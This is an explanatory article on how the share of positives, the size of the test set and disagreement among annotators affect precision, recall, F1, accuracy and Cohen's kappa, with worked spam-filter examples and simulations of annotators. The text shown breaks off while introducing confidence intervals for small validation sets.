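# How the share of positives and the size of the test set change precision, recall and F1

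## What precision, recall, F1 and accuracy measure, and how each depends on the share of positives

A binary classifier sorts items into two classes. It can be a spam filter, a blood test, or a radiologist looking for pneumonia on X-rays. One class, usually the one somebody is searching for, is called positive and the other negative. To measure how well a classifier works, evaluators run it on a test set, a collection of items whose correct answers (the reference labels) they already have. They then summarise the results in a score, usually accuracy, precision, recall or F1.

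Recall is more or less a property of the classifier, but precision, F1 and accuracy also depend on the share of positives in the test set. If a spam filter marks 90% of spam and wrongly marks 10% of ordinary mail, its F1 is 0.90 on a mailbox that is half spam, and 0.15 on a mailbox where one message in a hundred is spam. So when two papers report different F1 scores from different datasets, the gap may come from the datasets alone. To compare the scores, a reader first has to know how the share of positives affects each one.

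### The confusion matrix

Suppose the filter runs on 1,000 emails, 100 of them spam. It marks 90 of the 100 spam messages and misses 10. It also marks 90 of the 900 ordinary messages and lets the other 810 through. These four counts make up the filter's confusion matrix:

| | Marked as spam | Let through | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam (positive) | 90 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
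| Ordinary mail (negative) | 90 false positives (FP) | 810 true negatives (TN) | 900 |

The positive ratio, m, is the share of test items whose reference label is positive, here 100/1,000, or 10%. Medical writers call it prevalence, anomaly detection researchers call it the contamination rate, and others call it the base rate.

The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of positive items that the classifier labels positive: TP / (TP + FN) = 90/100 = 0.90. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative items that the classifier labels positive: FP / (FP + TN) = 90/900 = 0.10. Medical papers usually report specificity, which is one minus the FPR, or 0.90 here.

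Precision is the share of items a classifier labels positive that are positive, TP / (TP + FP). For this spam filter it is 90/180 = 0.50, so half of the mail it marks as spam is ordinary mail. The denominator adds true positives, which come from the positive class, to false positives, which come from the negative class, so precision depends on the relative sizes of the two classes.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). For the filter, F1 is 180/280 = 0.64. This is lower than the ordinary average of 0.50 and 0.90, which is 0.70, because a harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of its two inputs. A very high recall therefore cannot make up for a very low precision.

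Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly: (TP + TN) / total = 900/1,000 = 0.90. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and specificity, which is also 0.90 in this example.

### The same scores written in terms of m

A test set of n items contains n·m positives and n·(1 − m) negatives. The classifier's two rates then fix all four counts:

TP = n·m·TPR

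FN = n·m·(1 − TPR)

FP = n·(1 − m)·FPR

TN = n·(1 − m)·(1 − FPR)

Putting these into the definitions, the n cancels every time:

precision = m·TPR / (m·TPR + (1 − m)·FPR)

F1 = 2m·TPR / (m·(1 + TPR) + (1 − m)·FPR)

accuracy = m·TPR + (1 − m)·(1 − FPR)

Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, writes the three scores in equivalent forms. The test set size, n, cancels out, so a larger test set does not raise or lower any of the scores on average, though in a small one the measured rates will scatter around their true values.

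Precision is easiest to think about as odds. The ratio of true positives to false positives is (m / (1 − m)) × (TPR / FPR). The first factor is the odds of a positive in the test set, and the second is a property of the classifier. For the filter above, the second factor is 0.90/0.10 = 9. If spam and ordinary mail come in equal amounts, the odds that a marked message is spam are 9 to 1. With nine ordinary messages for each spam message, the odds are even. With 99 ordinary messages for each spam message, the odds are 1 to 11, which is a precision of 0.08.

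Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, tested whether this formula predicts measured precision. Williams trained a logistic regression classifier on artificial two-dimensional data and measured its precision at every level of recall on a test set of 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives. Those measurements were then used in the formula to predict precision at one positive per ten negatives. A second test set with 500 positives and 5,000 negatives gave a curve very close to the prediction, and Williams attributes the remaining differences to the smaller number of items.

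The table below compares the filter from the example (filter A: TPR 0.9, FPR 0.1) with one that marks a smaller share of both positives and negatives (filter B: TPR 0.6, FPR 0.05).

| Positive ratio | A: precision | A: F1 | A: accuracy | B: precision | B: F1 | B: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
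| 1% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.95 |

Filter A has an F1 of 0.15 on a set of 10,000 emails that includes 100 spam messages. It still marks 90 of the 100 spam messages, but it also marks a tenth of the 9,900 ordinary ones, or 990. Of the 1,080 messages it marks, only 90 are spam.

As spam gets rarer, Filter B's F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.18 while its accuracy rises from 0.78 to 0.95. Neither change means that the filter works better or worse on the 1% mailbox, because it treats each kind of message exactly as before.

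Accuracy behaves this way because it is a weighted average of two success rates, TPR on the positives and specificity on the negatives, with m as the weight. Rearranged:

accuracy = (1 − FPR) + m·(TPR − (1 − FPR))

This is a straight line in m, and its slope is the success rate on positives minus the success rate on negatives. Accuracy therefore stays constant only if the two rates are equal, as they are for filter A, which succeeds on 90% of each class. Filter B succeeds on 60% of the positives and 95% of the negatives, a slope of −0.35, so going from 50% positives to 10% adds 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 to its accuracy. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, calculated the metrics for a classifier with a TPR of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 at six shares of positives. As the share fell from 50% to 0.1%, accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90, while precision fell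 from 0.889 to 0.008 and F1 from 0.842 to 0.016.

Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight whatever their size, so it does not depend on m. It is 0.90 for filter A and 0.775 for filter B in every row. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for preferring it for this reason.

The table also shows that A has the higher F1 at 50% and 10% positives, while B has the higher F1 at 1%. The two F1 formulas give the same value, 0.46, at exactly 20 negatives per positive, or m = 4.8%. When positives are very rare, F1 is close to 2m·TPR/FPR, so the ranking depends only on TPR/FPR, which is 12 for B and 9 for A. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, plot such a crossing and warn that it allows cherry-picking, because an author can choose a class ratio at which the favoured classifier scores higher.

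### What F1 a classifier gets without looking at the items

An F1 of 0.64 is hard to interpret without knowing what an uninformed guess would score on the same test set. The simplest guess, called the always-positive baseline, is to label every item positive. This makes TPR and FPR both 1, so the formula gives an F1 of 2m / (1 + m). Flipping a fair coin for each item makes both rates 0.5 and gives an F1 of 2m / (1 + 2m).

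| Positive ratio | Always positive | Coin flip | F1 of filter A | F1 of filter B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Both guesses are examples of classifiers that label a random share q of the items positive. Such classifiers have recall q and precision m, so their F1 is 2mq / (m + q), which grows with q. Labelling everything positive therefore gives the highest F1 possible without information about the items. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) generalizes this by using the best result among these classifiers as the baseline for any score.

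An F1 of 0.65 is below the always-positive baseline on a balanced test set, but very good when 1% of the examples are positive. In the top row, where 90% of the mail is spam, filter A classifies nine out of ten messages correctly in both classes, yet scores slightly below a rule that marks every message as spam. The always-positive baseline has a higher F1 than a classifier when m, the share of positives, exceeds (TPR − FPR) / (1 − FPR). This threshold is 89% for filter A and 58% for filter B.

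When positives are rare, a rule that labels everything negative can have high accuracy. Baygin and colleagues compare this rule with a screening model on a test set of 10,000 with 100 positives. The model finds 80 of the positives and produces 495 false positives. The rule has the higher accuracy, 0.990 against 0.949, but its F1 is zero, while the model's is 0.237. Comparisons like this are behind the common advice that F1 is "especially useful in imbalanced settings", as Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) put it in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*. The advice is sound for choosing between classifiers on one test set when the positives are what matter. It doesn't justify comparing F1 across test sets with different shares of positives, and F1 changes fastest when that share is low.

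### Where F1 comes from, and what happens when the classes swap names

Precision, recall and F1 come from information retrieval, the study of search systems. If thirty documents in a collection of a million are relevant to a query, a system that returns nothing has an accuracy of 99.997%. People searching the collection don't care how many irrelevant documents the system correctly left out (the true negatives), so it made sense to use scores that don't count them. Flach and Kull write in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* that precision-recall analysis is properly used in applications where true negatives "do not add value". Powers, in *Evaluation* (2020), objects to the spread of these scores throughout machine learning, partly because they leave out how a classifier handles negative examples.

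F1 depends on the number of negatives, even though its formula leaves out true negatives. If a classifier's error rate on negatives is constant, more negatives bring more false positives, and F1 drops. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, F1 stays at 0.900 as TN rises from 0 to 10,000, with TP held at 90 and FN and FP at 10 each. F1 stays level there only because the false positive rate falls. With 10 true negatives, 10 false positives mean that the classifier gets half the negatives wrong; with 10,000, the same 10 mean that it gets about one in a thousand wrong.

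Because F1 leaves out true negatives, it also depends on which class is called positive, which is a convention. For filter A on the 1,000 emails, take "ordinary mail" as the positive class. The 810 correctly passed messages become true positives, the 90 wrongly marked ones become false negatives, and the 10 missed spam messages become false positives. F1 rises from 0.64 to 1,620/1,720 = 0.94. In a case that Baygin and colleagues calculate, with 50 positives among 1,000 items, the swap raises F1 from 0.727 to 0.984, while accuracy stays at 0.970. Two papers could report these two F1 scores for the same predictions if one treated "harmful" as the positive class and the other "harmless".

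### When the two rates stay fixed and when they do not

Every calculation so far has changed m and kept TPR and FPR fixed. This is the fixed-rates assumption, which machine-learning researchers also call label shift. Brabec and colleagues state it as the condition that the distribution of items within each class stays the same and only the proportion of positives to negatives varies. If the classifier and its cutoff also stay the same, the two rates cannot change.

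The assumption is safest when one class has been thinned out at random. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) notes that when positives are scarce, people building a test set often keep all of them and only a random sample of the negatives. Random sampling leaves FPR the same on average, but precision and F1 come out higher than they would be in real use, and the formulas correct them. Filter A, for example, would have a precision of 0.90 on a test set that is half spam and 0.08 in a mailbox with 1% spam. Because this correction is available, Brabec and colleagues advise against discarding data to make a test set match real-world proportions. They prefer the test set that measures the two rates most precisely, and compute precision from those rates. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling the output of language models, applies the same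 algebra to F1 and evaluates it at a class ratio chosen in advance.

Datasets from different places usually differ in the items within each class as well as in the share of positives, so a test's error rates can differ between them too. The medical literature calls this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces it to two sources. First, many diseases are a matter of degree, and a test mostly errs on people near the diagnostic cutoff, so its error rates depend on how many such people the sample contains. Second, some people without the disease have other conditions that resemble it. For example, a blood marker for heart failure can also be high in kidney failure, so patients with kidney failure but not heart failure are harder to classify correctly than healthy volunteers.

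Usher-Smith and colleagues give an invented example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. A doctor whose own patients have a 10% infection rate would calculate a precision of 78% from those rates. A second study tested the general population, also with a 10% infection rate, and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which give a precision of 50%. The doctor's correction for the share of positives was arithmetically right, but the orthopaedic patients were much easier to tell from infected ones than people who turn up with a sore throat are.

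In their simulations, sensitivity and specificity differed between two artificial populations that both had 20% diseased. They were 85% and 95% where many people lay near the cutoff, and 98% and 99% where few did. The formula above gives F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.97, so an equal share of positives is not enough to make two scores comparable.

It is harder to say how often this matters in practice. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, in which about one in three showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point increase in prevalence. Even at 0.1% per point, the change in specificity adds up over a large difference in m.

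The rates also depend on the classification threshold. Most classifiers give each item a numerical score and label it positive if the score is above a threshold. Baygin and colleagues applied five rules for choosing that threshold to the same scores on a test set of 2,000 items with 10% positives. TPR ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 and F1 from 0.515 to 0.738. If a team picks a new threshold for each dataset to get the best F1, a comparison across datasets mixes the effect of m with the effect of the threshold.

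Training data can retune a classifier without anyone intending it. The m in the formulas is the positive ratio of the test set. The positive ratio of the training set isn't in the formulas, but it can change TPR and FPR. Williams shows how this happens in a classifier that outputs probabilities. The odds it gives that an item is positive are the product of how much more common such an item is among positives than among negatives and the ratio of positives to negatives in training. Rarer positives in training lower the odds for every item by the same factor, so the items keep their order but fewer of them clear a probability cutoff of 0.5.

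A simulation by Li shows how large the effect can be. The data covered 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, of whom 2,775 reoffended. Li repeatedly replaced 30 randomly chosen reoffenders with 30 extra non-reoffenders. At each step Li split the data, retrained five standard models and scored them at a cutoff of 0.5, so the share of positives fell in both the training and test data. By 8% positives, the true positive rate had dropped almost to zero. Williams's relation explains the drop. In the original data, a model would predict reoffending only if a person's record was at least about 1.2 times as common among reoffenders as among the rest. In the final version the record had to be 11.6 times as common, and hardly any records were.

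The models had not become much worse at telling the two groups apart. Li also measured the area under the ROC curve, which stayed mostly flat. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, and it does not depend on any cutoff. Balanced accuracy, which does not depend on m when the rates are fixed, peaked near an even split and fell as the split became more uneven in either direction. Putting the rates from the original data into the F1 formula with m = 8% would have given a score well above the one that the retrained models got.

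## Simulated annotators of fixed skill, scored at different positive ratios

In real data, the positive ratio rarely changes alone. In Li's reoffending data, for example, retraining also changed the true positive rate. Nobody knows human annotators' true error rates, since evaluators can only score them against other annotators. A simulated annotator gives the correct label with a probability the experimenter sets. If its score differs between two test sets, the difference must come from the positive ratio, the agreement among annotators, or chance.

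### The coin-toss model

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, describe an annotator as a biased coin. They consider tasks like reading X-rays, where there is often no objective answer and the reference answer is the majority label, the one most experts chose. If three of five doctors see pneumonia, the majority label is positive and the agreement rate, p_d, is 0.6.

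The model assumes that the reference is always the majority label, that a further expert with similar training gives that label with probability p_d, and that experts label independently. The number of correct answers on N items then follows a binomial distribution. Expected accuracy is p_d, and the chance of at least r correct answers is the sum of C(N, k) · p_d^k · (1 − p_d)^(N − k) for k from r to N.

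This gives the following chances of scoring 80% or more:

| Agreement rate | 10 items | 100 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (same as a random labeller) | 0.05 | less than one in a billion |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.000016 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | above 0.99 |

A random labeller flipping a fair coin for each item scores at least 80% on ten items about once in 18 tries, but practically never on 100 items. An expert whose colleagues split 60 to 40 on every item also has almost no chance of reaching that score on 100 items. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that a low expert score may reflect the reference labels more than the expert, and that experts almost always need high agreement with each other to score well.

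To bring in the positive ratio, they derive the same formulas as in the previous section, with a TPR of p_d and an FPR of 1 − p_d. Accuracy and recall both come out as p_d, whatever m is. The other two scores depend on m:

precision = m·p_d / (m·p_d + (1 − m)·(1 − p_d))

F1 = 2m·p_d / (2m·p_d + 1 − p_d)

| Agreement rate | Precision / F1 at m = 0.01 | at m = 0.10 | at m = 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
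| 0.5 (same as a random labeller) | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 / 0.15 | 0.50 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.90 |

The top and bottom rows match the coin flip and filter A in the previous section. An expert who agrees with the majority nine times out of ten therefore has a lower F1 on a set with 1% positives than a random labeller has on a balanced set.

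Solving the F1 formula for the agreement rate p_d gives F1 / (F1 + 2m·(1 − F1)), where m is the share of positives. An F1 of 0.80 requires an agreement rate of 0.995 at 1% positives, 0.95 at 10%, 0.80 at 50% and 0.69 at 90%. Elangovan and colleagues advise against judging a model on an overall score below 80% without looking at agreement, sample size and m. For F1, that 80% threshold is harder to reach when positives are rarer.

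### The simulation

Elangovan and colleagues also simulated the model, with 500 items per run, ten annotations per item and positive ratios of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A random labeller served as the comparison. One way to repeat the experiment is:

1. Choose m and p_d. Give each of 500 items a majority label, with 500·m of them positive.
2. For each item, draw ten annotations. Each one equals the majority label with probability p_d and the opposite label otherwise.
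3. Treat the first annotation of every item as one annotator's work, the second as another's, and so on. Score each annotator against the majority labels.
4. Score a random labeller on the same items.
5. Repeat with fresh random numbers, record the mean and standard deviation of each score, then move on to the next values of m and p_d.

The reference in step 3 is the label fixed in step 1. Using the majority of the ten draws instead would change the reference when agreement is low. At p_d = 0.6, ten draws favour the wrong label 17% of the time and tie another 20%.

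In their results, accuracy and recall depended on the agreement rate and not on m, whereas the simulated expert's F1 fell as positives got rarer. The expert's lead over the random labeller was small at low agreement and grew as agreement rose. The F1 formula gives these averages for the same three ratios:

| Agreement rate | F1 at m = 0.1 | F1 at m = 0.3 | F1 at m = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
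| 0.5 (same as a random labeller) | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The annotator is the same in every column of the 0.9 row, but F1 falls by 0.26 when the share of positives goes from 50% to 10%. That drop is too large to be chance, since with 500 items a single run's F1 is typically within 0.01 to 0.04 of its average. The effect of m disappears only in the last row, where the annotator makes no errors.

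Elangovan and colleagues conclude from the narrow gap at low agreement that such data cannot separate a strong labeller from a weak one. That is strictly true only at p_d = 0.5, where the expert labels at random. At p_d = 0.6, it depends on the number of items. By the binomial formula, a random labeller ties or beats this expert on accuracy 41% of the time with ten items, about 9% of the time with 100, and less than 0.1% of the time with 500. The warning still matters in practice, because test sets rarely have 500 contested items.

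Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025) found the same effect of m in a separate simulation, reported in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*. They study software that detects seizures in newborns from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. In one large dataset, stretches without a seizure outnumber seizures by about 50 to 1. They generated artificial labels with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and raised the ratio of negatives to positives from 1:1 to 50:1. The area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.9, while false positives rose from fewer than one per true positive to more than five. By the formulas, precision fell from 0.90 to 0.15 and F1 from 0.90 to 0.26.

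### Annotators who lean towards one label

Accuracy does not depend on m because the coin-toss model gives the annotator the same error rate on positives and negatives. Real annotators often have a higher error rate on one class than the other, such as a cautious doctor who marks anything suspicious or a sceptical one who waits for clear signs.

Two annotators have the same balanced accuracy, 0.90. The cautious one catches 98% of positives and wrongly marks 18% of negatives as positive, while the sceptical one catches 82% of positives and wrongly marks 2% of negatives.

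| Positive ratio | F1 in the coin-toss model, p_d = 0.9 | Cautious: accuracy / F1 | Sceptical: accuracy / F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.84 / 0.54 | 0.96 / 0.82 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.82 / 0.10 | 0.98 / 0.43 |

On a balanced set, accuracy does not distinguish the cautious annotator from the sceptical one, and the cautious annotator has a slightly higher F1. At 1% positives, the sceptical annotator's F1 is four times the cautious annotator's. A simulation with one skill number per annotator would not show this reversal, which is why Kljajic and colleagues also generated "over-raters" and "under-raters", who mark too much or too little.

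Their data include a real case. Three experts labelled EEG recordings from Helsinki, and the share of samples marked as a seizure differed from expert to expert. At least two of them marked a seizure in 12.6% of samples. From the vote counts, an expert's label matched the majority 93% of the time on those samples and 98% of the time on the rest, so dissent was more than three times as common on positives. (Each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so both figures are somewhat flattering.)

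Even so, the F1 formula closely matches the experts' pooled F1 against the majority. Putting their overall accuracy of 0.97 into the formula as p_d gives 0.90, and the actual value is 0.89. F1 equals 2m·recall / (2m·recall + 1 − accuracy), so if the accuracy is right, a modest error in recall changes F1 little. The model is further off on recall, giving 0.97 when the experts' recall is 0.93.

Unequal rates can also appear when every item fits the coin-toss model. For example, a test set might contain 800 clear-cut items with an agreement rate of 0.95, of which 5% are positive, and 200 contested items with an agreement rate of 0.6, of which half are positive. Contested items then make up 100 of the 140 positives. Over all 1,000 items, an expert has a recall of 0.70, a specificity of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.62. The simple formula, with the average agreement rate of 0.88 and m = 14%, would give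 an F1 of 0.67. Elangovan and colleagues give an extended version for such mixtures, which sums the expected counts across groups before dividing. Using it requires the agreement rate and positive ratio of every group, which few papers report.

F1 can also be higher than p_d, when 2m > 2m·p_d + 1 − p_d. For any annotator who sometimes errs, this simplifies to m > 0.5. With 90% positives, an annotator with p_d = 0.6 has an F1 of 0.73. So F1 overstates an annotator's accuracy when most items are positive and understates it when few are.

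### Ten items, one of them positive

The F1 formula divides expected counts by expected counts. The average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages, so the formula doesn't give the average F1 over many test sets. Its result is close to that average when the test sets are large. When they are small, the average can be calculated exactly.

Suppose a test set has ten items, one of them positive, and the annotator has p_d = 0.9. The annotator misses the positive item with probability 0.1, which makes F1 zero regardless of the other nine answers. Otherwise there is one true positive, and F1 is 2/(2 + FP), where FP is the number of negatives wrongly marked positive. Each of the nine negatives has a 0.1 probability of being marked this way.

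| Result | F1 | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finds the positive, no false positives | 1.00 | 34.9% |
| Finds it, one false positive | 0.67 | 34.9% |
| Finds it, two false positives | 0.50 | 15.5% |
| Finds it, three false positives | 0.40 | 4.0% |
| Finds it, four or more false positives | 0.33 or less | 0.7% |
| Misses the positive | 0 | 10.0% |

The average F1 is 0.68 and the standard deviation is 0.30. The formula gives 0.64, a score that no annotator can get on this test set.

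The annotator's skill is the same in every row. If two annotators with p_d = 0.9 each label a set like this, their F1 scores differ by 0.3 or more 57% of the time. A reader who saw 1.00 for one and 0.50 for the other would probably call the first much better, although the difference is due entirely to chance. Accuracy varies much less, with a standard deviation of 0.09, because all ten items count equally towards it, while F1 depends heavily on the one positive item.

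### Cohen's kappa changes with the positive ratio too

Researchers who want to know how reliable their annotators are usually report an agreement coefficient. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two annotators for the agreement they would reach by chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures, gives the formula as

kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

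P_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same overall proportion of positive labels but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. P_e depends on the positive ratio, so correcting for chance does not by itself make kappa comparable across datasets.

Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, simulated annotators who copy each item's hidden true label with probability 0.9 and flip it otherwise. Two annotators agree when both copy the label or both flip it, so P_o = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 at any positive ratio. If m is the true share of positives, each annotator marks a share q = 0.1 + 0.8m of the items as positive, and P_e = q² + (1 − q)². The table gives the resulting values, along with F1 when one annotator's labels serve as the reference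 for the other. AC1 is an alternative coefficient that Kilem Gwet proposed for lopsided data.

| Positive ratio | P_o | P_e | Cohen's kappa | AC1 | F1 of one annotator against the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

In Menzner and Leidner's simulation, a measure closely related to Cohen's kappa averaged 0.52 at 20% positives, 0.63 at 50% and 0.52 at 80%. This measure falls towards both extremes, whereas F1 keeps rising with the share of positives.

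The same thing happens with human raters. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* uses yes-or-no ratings of 60 eyes, on which two examiners agreed in 53 cases (88%). Both said yes for 52 eyes and no for one, and kappa was only 0.18. Rearranging the agreed cases by hand into 27 yes and 26 no, while leaving the seven disagreements alone, raised kappa to 0.77.

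Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* attributes it to an outcome that is very common or very rare, or to a rater who strongly favours one label. Whether this is a defect depends on what kappa is used for. Suppose the two simulated annotators label 10,000 items with 1% positives. Both mark 180 items as positive, but 99 of those are actually negative. On another 1,800 items, one says positive and the other says negative. Their kappa of 0.07 fairly describes how little their positive labels overlap. It doesn't show that they are less careful than annotators with a kappa of 0.64 on balanced data, because both pairs make the same number of errors per item.

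AC1 avoids the drop but can be high when the labels are poor. When Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who ignored the true labels and marked 20% of items at random, AC1 averaged 0.53, while the kappa-type coefficient stayed near zero. Kljajic and colleagues found that with more than about ten negatives per positive, AC1 stayed above 0.9 even if one set of labels missed every positive.

Kappa is still useful within one dataset, where all raters face the same positive ratio. Kljajic and colleagues tested whether a rater is as good as an expert by substituting the rater for each panel member in turn and checking whether the panel's agreement dropped. At 25 negatives per positive, the kappa version of the test distinguished simulated experts from non-experts with a weighted accuracy of 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the AC1 version. Across datasets, verbal labels such as "moderate"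 or "substantial" agreement mean little unless the positive ratio is reported with them. James cites a survey of 591 language datasets and notes that many dataset papers report kappa without accounting for class imbalance.

### Does annotator agreement limit a model's score?

Many researchers treat the agreement between annotators as the highest score a model could reach. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), which includes a pilot study in astronomy, reports a kappa of 0.17 between human readers and calls it the most consequential number in the study "because it caps everything". But the five AI models in that study agreed with a professional annotation team at kappas from 0.17 to 0.26, so they all matched or exceeded the supposed cap.

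Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used a simulation to argue the claim in their title, *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Each item has one feature x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and an annotator labels it positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Two annotators following this rule each label half of the 1,000 training items, and both label all 100 test items. A logistic regression is trained on the training labels. Over 100 repetitions, the model's F1 against the annotators averaged 0.67, and the annotators' F1 against each other averaged 0.58. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16.

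In the coin-toss model, a classifier that always gives the majority label can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, because only one side of its comparison is noisy. Two annotators who each give the majority label with probability p agree at a rate of p² + (1 − p)², while the classifier agrees with either of them at a rate of p. The classifier's rate is higher by (1 − p)·(2p − 1), which is positive whenever p is between 0.5 and 1. With p = 0.9, the rate is 0.82 between the annotators and 0.90 between the classifier and either annotator.

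Richie and colleagues then ran harder versions of the simulation. They gave the two annotators different thresholds, made the annotators more consistent, hid from the model a second feature that the annotators used, and in half the cases added random noise to the model's labels. The model scored above annotator agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. All eight exceptions involved a hidden feature, and seven also had a noisy model. A model can therefore fall below annotator agreement, typically because it lacks information that people use. Richie and colleagues suspect that this was usual for older models and helped sustain the belief that agreement is a ceiling. Agreement also predicts model scores to some degree, as the two F1 scores had a correlation of 0.48 across the 100 repetitions of the basic simulation.

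Elangovan and colleagues argue that a model's lead over humans means little when agreement is low. With p_d = 0.6 and 100 items, a labeller has a 52% chance of scoring between 50% and 60% accuracy, and a 97% chance of scoring between 50% and 70%. A model could therefore beat a human annotator by luck, and neither has a realistic chance of reaching 80%. They recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, as they do for radiologists and AI models reading chest X-rays.

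This is a good argument against ranking a model and a human on one small, contested test set. But it doesn't show that the ceiling holds, because luck cannot account for an average lead of 0.09 in F1 over 100 repetitions. Elangovan and colleagues also write that at p_d = 0.6 the expected accuracy is 60% for both humans and machines, but this follows only if the machine also gives the majority label 60% of the time. A model that has learned which answer most experts prefer could give that answer every time.

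The highest score such a model could reach depends on the reference. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, distinguishes scoring against one randomly chosen annotator from scoring against a majority vote, and points out that the vote is itself partly random when there are few voters. The next table applies this to binary labels. The first column is the share of all experts who prefer the more popular label, and the best possible model always gives that label.

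| Share preferring the popular label | Two experts agree | Best model against one expert | Best model against a five-expert majority | A sixth expert against that majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The real limit in each row is higher than the agreement between experts. In the middle row, the best model could score 0.94 against the majority of five experts, while a sixth expert would average 0.77.

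The limit for a real dataset is hard to find because the true share in the first column is unknown and a few votes overstate it. If experts split evenly on every item, the true share is 0.5. But three voters are unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the observed agreement rate averages 0.75. It averages 0.69 with five voters and 0.62 with ten. Elangovan and colleagues assume that the observed rate is close to the true one, which is a strong assumption with three voters and, to a lesser degree, with five.

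Inoshita measured how much this matters on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 annotators each. With the labels grouped into seven classes, the estimated minimum error against a random annotator ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method. The estimated share of one classifier's error that was unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, though a share above 100% is impossible. The only conclusion that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable.

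## Validation sets with few positives: how uncertain an F1 score is

A team validating a real classifier usually has one labelled test set and gets one F1 score from it, whereas an experimenter with a simulated annotator can average its scores over thousands of test sets. When positives are few, that single score can be far from the classifier's average, as in the ten-item example.

Two recent papers evaluate classifiers on fewer than 30 positives each. *Spectroscopy-informed Deep Learning Searches for Photometric Little Red Dots in JWST Surveys* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for a rare type of compact red object in telescope images. Its validation set has 25 positives, so finding or missing one object changes recall by 0.04. *Automating the Expert Eye* (2026) tests a model that picks out rare events in force curves, which record the pull on a sample as an instrument stretches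 it. Only 13 of the 970 curves in the test set are positive. The model found 12 of them and wrongly marked 77 of the 957 negatives as positive.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated from the test set by a method that should capture the true score in 95% of test sets. The true score is the one the classifier would get on an unlimited supply of similar items. A method's coverage is the share of its intervals that contain the true score. If a method's 95% intervals have a coverage of 80%, they are too narrow or in the wrong place, and they make the score look more certain than it is.

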